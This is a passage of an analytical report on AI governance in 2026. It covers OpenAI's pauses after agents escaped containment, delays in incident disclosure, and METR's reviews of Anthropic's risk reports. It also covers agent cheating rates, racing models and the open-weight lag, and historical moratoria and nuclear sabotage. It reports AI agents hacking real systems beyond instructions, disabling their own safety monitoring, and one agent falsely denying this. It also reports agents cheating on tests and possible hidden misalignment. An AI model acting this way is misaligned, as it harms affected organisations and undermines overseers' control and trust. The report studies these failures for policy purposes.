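OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The wider halt may have been shorter, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing other incidents on 25 September.

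OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but under the August procedure a person could take up to an hour to give that order after the monitoring system finds a problem. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the Hugging Face hack showed the company that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

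#### Did any rule require the pauses?

No regulator ordered either pause. The closest thing to a requirement was the guidance in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* for Critical models, which is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

This requirement did not clearly apply in August, because OpenAI did not confirm Astra's Critical rating until 1 September. It did apply by late September, and the escape had shown that one of the company's main safeguards did not work. Continuing as before would have been hard to reconcile with the framework. But OpenAI's leaders decide when safeguards are sufficient, and the company was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

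SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases. A court might therefore find that OpenAI had no legal duty to stop.

The framework may have made it easier for staff to argue for a pause, but the pauses followed a public hack and a containment failure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have paused without the framework, or without the publicity.

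#### How much did the pauses slow development?

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the invented rates used earlier, stopping all dangerous work everywhere for 25 days would lower the risk by about half a percentage point, and a pause at one company would lower it by less. Any larger benefit has to come from the better containment and monitoring that OpenAI built during the pauses.

Other developers did not stop. Axios reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. By late September both companies had reported slowing some reinforcement learning, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Yet in November ABC News reported that Anthropic's development was speeding up, even though its chief executive had called for a slowdown (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown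 calls, group says*, 2026).

OpenAI says pausing hurt it competitively. It now wants developers to adopt shared limits and to show that their safeguards work before they pass each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the limits would be, but it fits the earlier example of the two companies that both skip testing. A company may take an expensive precaution for a few weeks after a scandal, but it will find this harder to keep up if its rivals do not do the same.

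### What the incidents show about reporting

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. People affected by such incidents sometimes waited months to hear about them. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

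OpenAI disclosed in September that agents searching U.S. federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon reports that some found developer keys for a Department of Education data service but gathered only public information. Others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluator Transluce added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The public might not have heard of that attempt without an outside evaluator.

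Some delays happen because the developer has not noticed the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

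Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material METR had requested, and found a fourth case among them that dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's request was useful before METR had published anything, because it made the company look at its records again.

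British government testers at AISI found another case besides these four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests, and has since stopped. Government evaluators can make mistakes with containment too, but AISI published its own report in August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment.

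SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would have done little about most of these delays. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a September report in Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, that the law had not covered the first hacks by rogue AI. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside testing and significantly increases catastrophic risk, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025). An agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside both definitions.

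The number of incidents a developer discloses is a poor guide to how careful it is. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more problems than one that searches none. If regulators or customers punished companies just for disclosing many incidents, they would encourage companies to search less.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Better conduct lowers the risk only if the safeguards work, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is one of the most careful attempts to check. It examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

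The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that METR staff received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known misalignment is unlikely to do great harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage in many of the remaining cases.

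METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They could not establish that the models had no hidden aims.

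In the fault tree, a catastrophe requires a system that both gains a decisive advantage and acts unsafely. If a model is too weak to gain that advantage, the risk is low however it would behave, so a low rating is little evidence that its developer has made it safe. A low rating that depends on the model being weak also stops being reassuring as models improve.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (filters that look for dangerous requests or answers) it uses against chemical and biological misuse. During those months, the company could have sincerely said it had the safeguard it had promised.

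Greater access has helped evaluators more than it has helped the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable safety aim, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement.

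Cotra argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing and verification people are discussing. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test might mean that training made the model safer, or only that it taught the model to pass such tests. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but cannot yet say how much a good result should lower estimates of the risk.

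### Cheating rates

In early December the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The results differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
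| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers operate in the United States and are covered by the White House accord, yet the worst rate is nearly 80 times the best. The shared rules may have some effect, but they do not bring developers close to a common standard.

These figures are not enough to tell whether OpenAI's pauses and new monitoring caused its low rate. Google's two models fall under the same safety framework, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. They may differ in size, in the tasks they trained on and in how much effort Google put into discouraging cheating. A weaker model might also cheat more because it cannot solve the task honestly, and another might recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

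Cheating can also be hard to detect, and a model that hid it well could look honest. NIST, the American standards agency, reviewed records of earlier tests for cheating, such as agents finding solution information they were not supposed to have. It warned that its figures showed what its detection tool had found and were not absolute claims about any model.

Agents that rarely cheat in short tests may still misbehave in longer work. In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

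To learn whether a company's rules made the difference, Gray Swan would need to run the same scenarios on versions of a model that differ only in the safety measures the rules require. Developers would have to supply these versions, because outsiders cannot make them.

### Has law done more than promises?

Rules and promises have probably not changed what developers do so far. OpenAI made the largest known changes in practice, its pauses and the safeguards that followed, without an order from any regulator. Laws have mainly required companies to write down their promises, keep them and report certain failures.

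That is better evidence about the laws that passed than about what law can do. The stricter American bills have not become law, so nobody has seen how developers would respond to a state licence or a limit on the pace of development. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August. The law may also have had effects that outsiders cannot see. For example, OpenAI's executives might have been quicker to pause because they knew that breaking a published promise could now be illegal.

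A fair test would compare the same kind of conduct with and without a legal duty, before and after the duty began. Reporting delays would suit this well, because an organisation that suffered a break-in may have recorded when it happened and when the developer called. Suppose the average delay falls from 90 days to 20 for incidents that a new law covers, and from 90 days to 60 for those it does not. Publicity and other pressures would probably explain 30 days of the fall in each group, and the law would be the likely cause of the remaining 40 days in the covered group.

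SB 53 covers too few incidents to provide such a test. A law that required developers to report every break-in by an AI agent would cover many more. But companies might search less thoroughly if each discovery created a legal duty, so researchers would have to check for that. If reports arrived sooner but outside evaluators kept finding incidents that developers had missed, the law would have done more to speed up reporting than to improve developers' conduct.

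## Does restraint hold when the work can move abroad or be done by AI?

When a developer holds back, a competitor at home or abroad may do the work instead. The developer that held back then loses its lead, and the world faces about as much risk as before. Automation makes restraint even harder, because most methods of managing research rely on influencing the people who do it, and AI is taking over a growing share of their work.

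### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up when each wants to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A weak team can therefore beat a stronger one by skimping on safety. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains less by skimping.

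Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more likely to fail if it does win, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

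s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, skimping never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

When µ = 1, two teams at full enmity each choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving their enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams at full enmity, the chance is 80%. The table also includes results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for teams that know more.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every other's |
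|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by taking risks. When every team knows the others' capabilities too, the strongest team also takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams knew almost nothing about their capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with almost every model, so rivals can see how close they are.

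This complicates the case for having states inspect each other's projects. However, inspections might build trust, and lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Between two teams at half enmity, full knowledge is also safer than each team knowing only about itself.

In the model, a company that stops alone reduces the risk only slightly. If one of five teams drops out at full enmity and with no knowledge, the risk falls from 80% to 75%. The real reduction may be smaller, because the model treats teams as interchangeable, whereas the first to drop out of a real race would probably be one of the more careful. Merging teams or reducing their enmity lowers the risk more reliably. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that the first AI determines the outcome. If followers can still catch up after the first success, teams have less reason to skimp on precautions.

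### How much time a leader can buy

If the leader in AI development stops, the world gains at least the time its followers need to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that time by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until the next release, and Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November.

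The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from an average of about three months in October 2025 to four months since January 2026.

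Public tests may understate how far behind open-weight models are, because developers can prepare for these tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

At the invented rates used earlier, a company that gives up its lead by stopping all dangerous work for six and a half months lowers the risk only from 67% to 63%.

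The true gap could be wider, since Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If their internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, their lead would last about six months after a halt to training, instead of three. But Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, which would narrow the gap again. All these figures compare open-weight models with the closed frontier as a whole. If Anthropic stopped alone, its nearest rivals would be other American companies, which are much closer to it than the open-weight developers are.

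### Why a follower might slow down

Followers progress more easily because they can see which of the leader's products work, hire people who know how to build them, and train their own models on the leader's outputs. Once they reach the point where the leader stopped, they have to make further progress without this help.

Suppose a follower is three months behind, and dangerous AI is six months of progress beyond the leader's present model. If the leader stops and the follower keeps its present speed, dangerous AI arrives in nine months instead of six. If the follower slows to half speed once it catches up and has nobody to copy, dangerous AI arrives in 15 months. In that case, the leader's restraint delays it by nine months, three times the measured lag.

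Nobody has observed such a halt, so the half-speed figure is a guess. Followers might also speed up, because investors, customers and some of the leader's staff could move to the followers, who could also buy chips the leader no longer wanted.

### Distillation, smuggling and export controls

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). One American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). American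 developers could slow their followers considerably by keeping their best models private if distillation is the main reason, but less if it is only one of several.

Chips are harder to copy, but they can be smuggled. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled, which he had only recently come to believe. Smugglers can supply a developer with useful amounts of computing power, but the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips working together and a great deal of electricity, so smuggling on that scale would be much harder to hide.

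China may itself limit some of this displacement. In October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. A foreign developer could therefore still download a published Chinese model, which is the easiest way for restricted work to continue elsewhere.

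Moving the work abroad can also make it less safe. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that a successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

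Developers that trail the leaders can be careful too. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured that model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in, but Moonshot's decision is evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will always do whatever American ones refuse to.

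### Two research moratoria

Two cases in biology are evidence that research bans can hold, though opponents of a halt often argue that they never do. Neither case tested a ban on a hugely profitable technology.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, but not most other work in molecular biology. The letter had no legal force, but by most accounts laboratories around the world complied.

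The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

Some work moved abroad under the guidelines. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted bacteria to produce human insulin took its experiment to Porton Down, a British biological defence site, because a laboratory there was secure enough to meet the American rules. The work moved somewhere safer because the researchers still had to follow their own country's rules abroad.

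The second moratorium had a narrower reach. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. It asked scientists already funded to do such work to pause voluntarily. The pause did not bind private funders or other governments. It initially affected about 20 projects, and NIH later let roughly half continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

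The funding pause clearly stopped some work, since researchers who depended on NIH could not easily replace its money. It is less clear whether similar work increased elsewhere. Scientists with other funders did not have to report their work to the American government, so the lack of a well-documented move abroad is only weak evidence that none took place.

AI differs from both cases in ways that mostly make restraint harder. In 1974 the biotechnology industry barely existed, and the scientists who asked for the moratorium were respected leaders in their field. AI companies have private investors, enormous potential profits and rivals in another superpower. The moratorium of 1974–75 also ended before anyone had to give up much, while a halt to developing superintelligence might have to last for years.

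In one respect, AI is easier to control than recombinant DNA research was, because frontier AI needs advanced chips that only a few factories can make. Recombinant DNA experiments needed fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, so a government could not have enforced a worldwide ban by controlling supplies.

### How fast AI is learning to do AI research

METR gives AI models tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks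 with checkable answers.

AI models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it can take months to learn whether the choice was right.

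The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

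A tenfold increase in AI time horizons is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

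Data from inside the companies suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Neither kind of figure is simply correct, because real research tasks are often vague and staff may delegate the ones they expect an agent to find difficult. But anyone who expects AI to replace researchers soon has to explain why OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

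### Is AI already speeding up the laboratories?

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. It based this estimate on an unusually close study. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal test scores, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

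The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up.

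Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, though its estimate of AI's share is much more tentative. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. A government that relied on public releases could therefore miss it.

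Anthropic's formal threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

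OpenAI also reports faster research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

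### Fewer people to persuade

Laboratories have always depended on researchers who could refuse to do dangerous work. If 1,000 people do all of a company's research and 100 of them resign in protest, the company loses a tenth of its research effort. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, the same resignations would remove only a hundredth. Appeals to researchers' consciences would have less effect for the same reason, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers if the company stopped replacing people who left.

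AI has not fully replaced human researchers yet. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause. METR's tests suggest that AI is worst at this kind of judgement. While that remains true, a handful of senior researchers may have more influence than before, because the work of thousands of agents depends on their choices. Resignations will therefore probably have the most influence now, and much less once AI can choose research directions well.

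### Compute becomes the main control

A company can copy an AI researcher freely, but each copy and its experiments need chips. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI help speeds up research work without directly giving a company more chips or data. Research also gets harder as people use up the easiest ideas. AI must therefore make research work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For example, if progress rose with the square root of research effort while compute stayed the same, doubling progress would take four times the effort.

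Limits on compute would restrict how many AI researchers a developer could run and how many experiments those researchers could try. They would also make it harder for the work to move elsewhere. A follower can download a model almost as good as the leader's within months, but it cannot run a comparable research programme without a comparable number of chips.

Limits on computing have two weaknesses. First, automated researchers may find ways to do more with the same chips, which would make any fixed limit less effective faster than human researchers have. Second, developers use the same kinds of chip to serve customers and to do research, so an inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would not know how many were being used to develop a more capable successor. Enforcing a limit on research alone would require access to the developer's records, while a limit on all computing would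 also restrict useful services.

### Research that outpaces review

Faster research leaves less time to decide whether it should continue. If METR's trend holds, AI models' time horizons (the length of the tasks they can complete) grow by about 60% in 11 weeks, which is how long METR's team spent at Anthropic. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's automated research covered the models of 15 July and appeared on 5 November. Time horizons would have more than doubled between those dates. They would grow about 32-fold over the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

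A careful review can therefore reach correct conclusions about models that a company has already replaced. The automatic milestones that Bengio and colleagues suggested would help, because work could stop before a review was finished. Reviewers would still have to decide when it could restart.

AI might help the reviewers keep up. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models during the study, and that METR used them mostly to analyse data. But an evaluator that relies on a developer's AI has to consider whether that AI is trustworthy, which may be the question it is trying to answer. The evaluator could check a sample of the results by hand or use a rival company's model, though either would use up some of the time saved.

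## Does sabotage delay a project or harden it?

Barrett and Baum predicted that covert action would slow a dangerous project for a while but might also anger the public, strengthen the leaders' resolve and drive the work into hiding. As far as the public record shows, nobody has tested this prediction on a frontier AI project. The best evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have attacked with bombs, computer viruses and assassinations since 1942.

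### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet virus, Barrett and Baum's example, apparently damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from international inspectors' reports. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 8,700 centrifuges. Up to 10% of the centrifuges normally broke each year, but this time Iran lost more than that within a few months.

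How quickly the plant recovered depends on the measure. The stockpile figures below come from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, and the rest from Albright and colleagues.

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Output of enriched uranium | Rose between November 2009 and February 2010, then held steady for many months |
| Uranium gas used for each kilogram of output | Increased between February and August 2010 |
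| Worst-hit section of the plant | Had fewer centrifuges ready to run in August 2010 than in November 2009 |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | Grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013 |

Estimates of the delay differ partly because analysts use different measures. In January 2011, the New York Times reported that Stuxnet had significantly delayed Iran's nuclear efforts, according to World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Albright's institute concluded a month later that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), judged that it had at most temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment.

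Analysts also have to guess what Iran would have produced without the virus. Output rose, but it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve, so it might have risen faster without Stuxnet. It is not certain that Stuxnet broke the machines. Albright and colleagues thought it a reasonable explanation, but the centrifuges could also have failed because they were badly made. The evidence supports little more than a delay of some months to the plant's expansion.

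Barzashka (2013) goes further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, arguing that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes two of her reasons: the virus made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, and it convinced the rest of the world that the programme had suffered a major setback, which left Iran "to progress quietly". The first reason matches Barrett and Baum's prediction. The second is a drawback they did not list, but it is less convincing here because the United States and Europe imposed much harsher sanctions on Iran between 2010 and 2012.

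### Osirak

Iraq's reaction to an Israeli air raid is the main example of sabotage hardening a project. On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

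Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), describes how Iraq's nuclear programme changed after the attack. Saddam Hussein brought back the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and eventually put him in charge. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was gone while the real work continued elsewhere.

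Ten weeks after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, a US State Department assessment concluded that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's research but might have increased Iraq's interest in getting a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's argument the best case that the raid worked. Iraq had planned to make a bomb from the reactor's plutonium. After the raid it had to enrich uranium instead, and it had not solved the resulting supply and engineering problems by the 1991 Gulf War. Tamsett concludes that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb in that war.

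Reiter replies that the reactor would have been a poor source of plutonium. Most estimates of its yield ranged from one to eight kilograms a year, and even a very advanced bomb needs about five. French technicians worked at the site every day and would probably have noticed any diversion, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel. Iraq also had not solved several bomb design problems, which would have delayed it whichever material it used.

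Reiter has the better case on what the reactor could have produced, but it is harder to say what Saddam would have done if Israel had left it alone. He might have started a secret programme later anyway, and Reiter claims only that the raid probably brought it forward. Iraq also never finished that programme, because it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Inspectors then dismantled what the wartime bombing had missed. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that without the invasion, Iraq might have had a nuclear weapon by the mid-1990s.

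### From an open raid to a covert one

Israel's bombing of Osirak was public, so Saddam could hardly ignore it. A covert attack gives leaders more room to play down the damage. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that hostile software had caused problems for only "a limited number of our centrifuges". Public anger is therefore more likely after an open attack, or after somebody exposes a covert one. None of these studies measured public opinion, so the popular backlash is the least tested part of Barrett and Baum's prediction.

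After either kind of attack, a government that learns its plant is vulnerable has a reason to move or conceal the work, even if it does not know who attacked.

Israel had also tried covert action against Osirak before the raid. In April 1979 explosions in a French warehouse damaged the reactor's core as it awaited shipment. Bombers attacked the offices of European suppliers, and assassins killed three of the project's scientists. None of this stopped the project. Ramberg thinks destroying the core would have delayed Iraq by years, whereas the cyberattacks on Iran seem to have delayed it by only months. The length of the delay depends on whether the saboteur destroys something the target cannot easily replace.

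### Sixteen attacks on nuclear sites

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks had less effect, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

The result for peacetime attacks seems to rest on very few cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Osirak and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work at one site and depended on foreign help, and France refused to assist Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack on Iran to achieve less, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites and had enough experts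 to rebuild.

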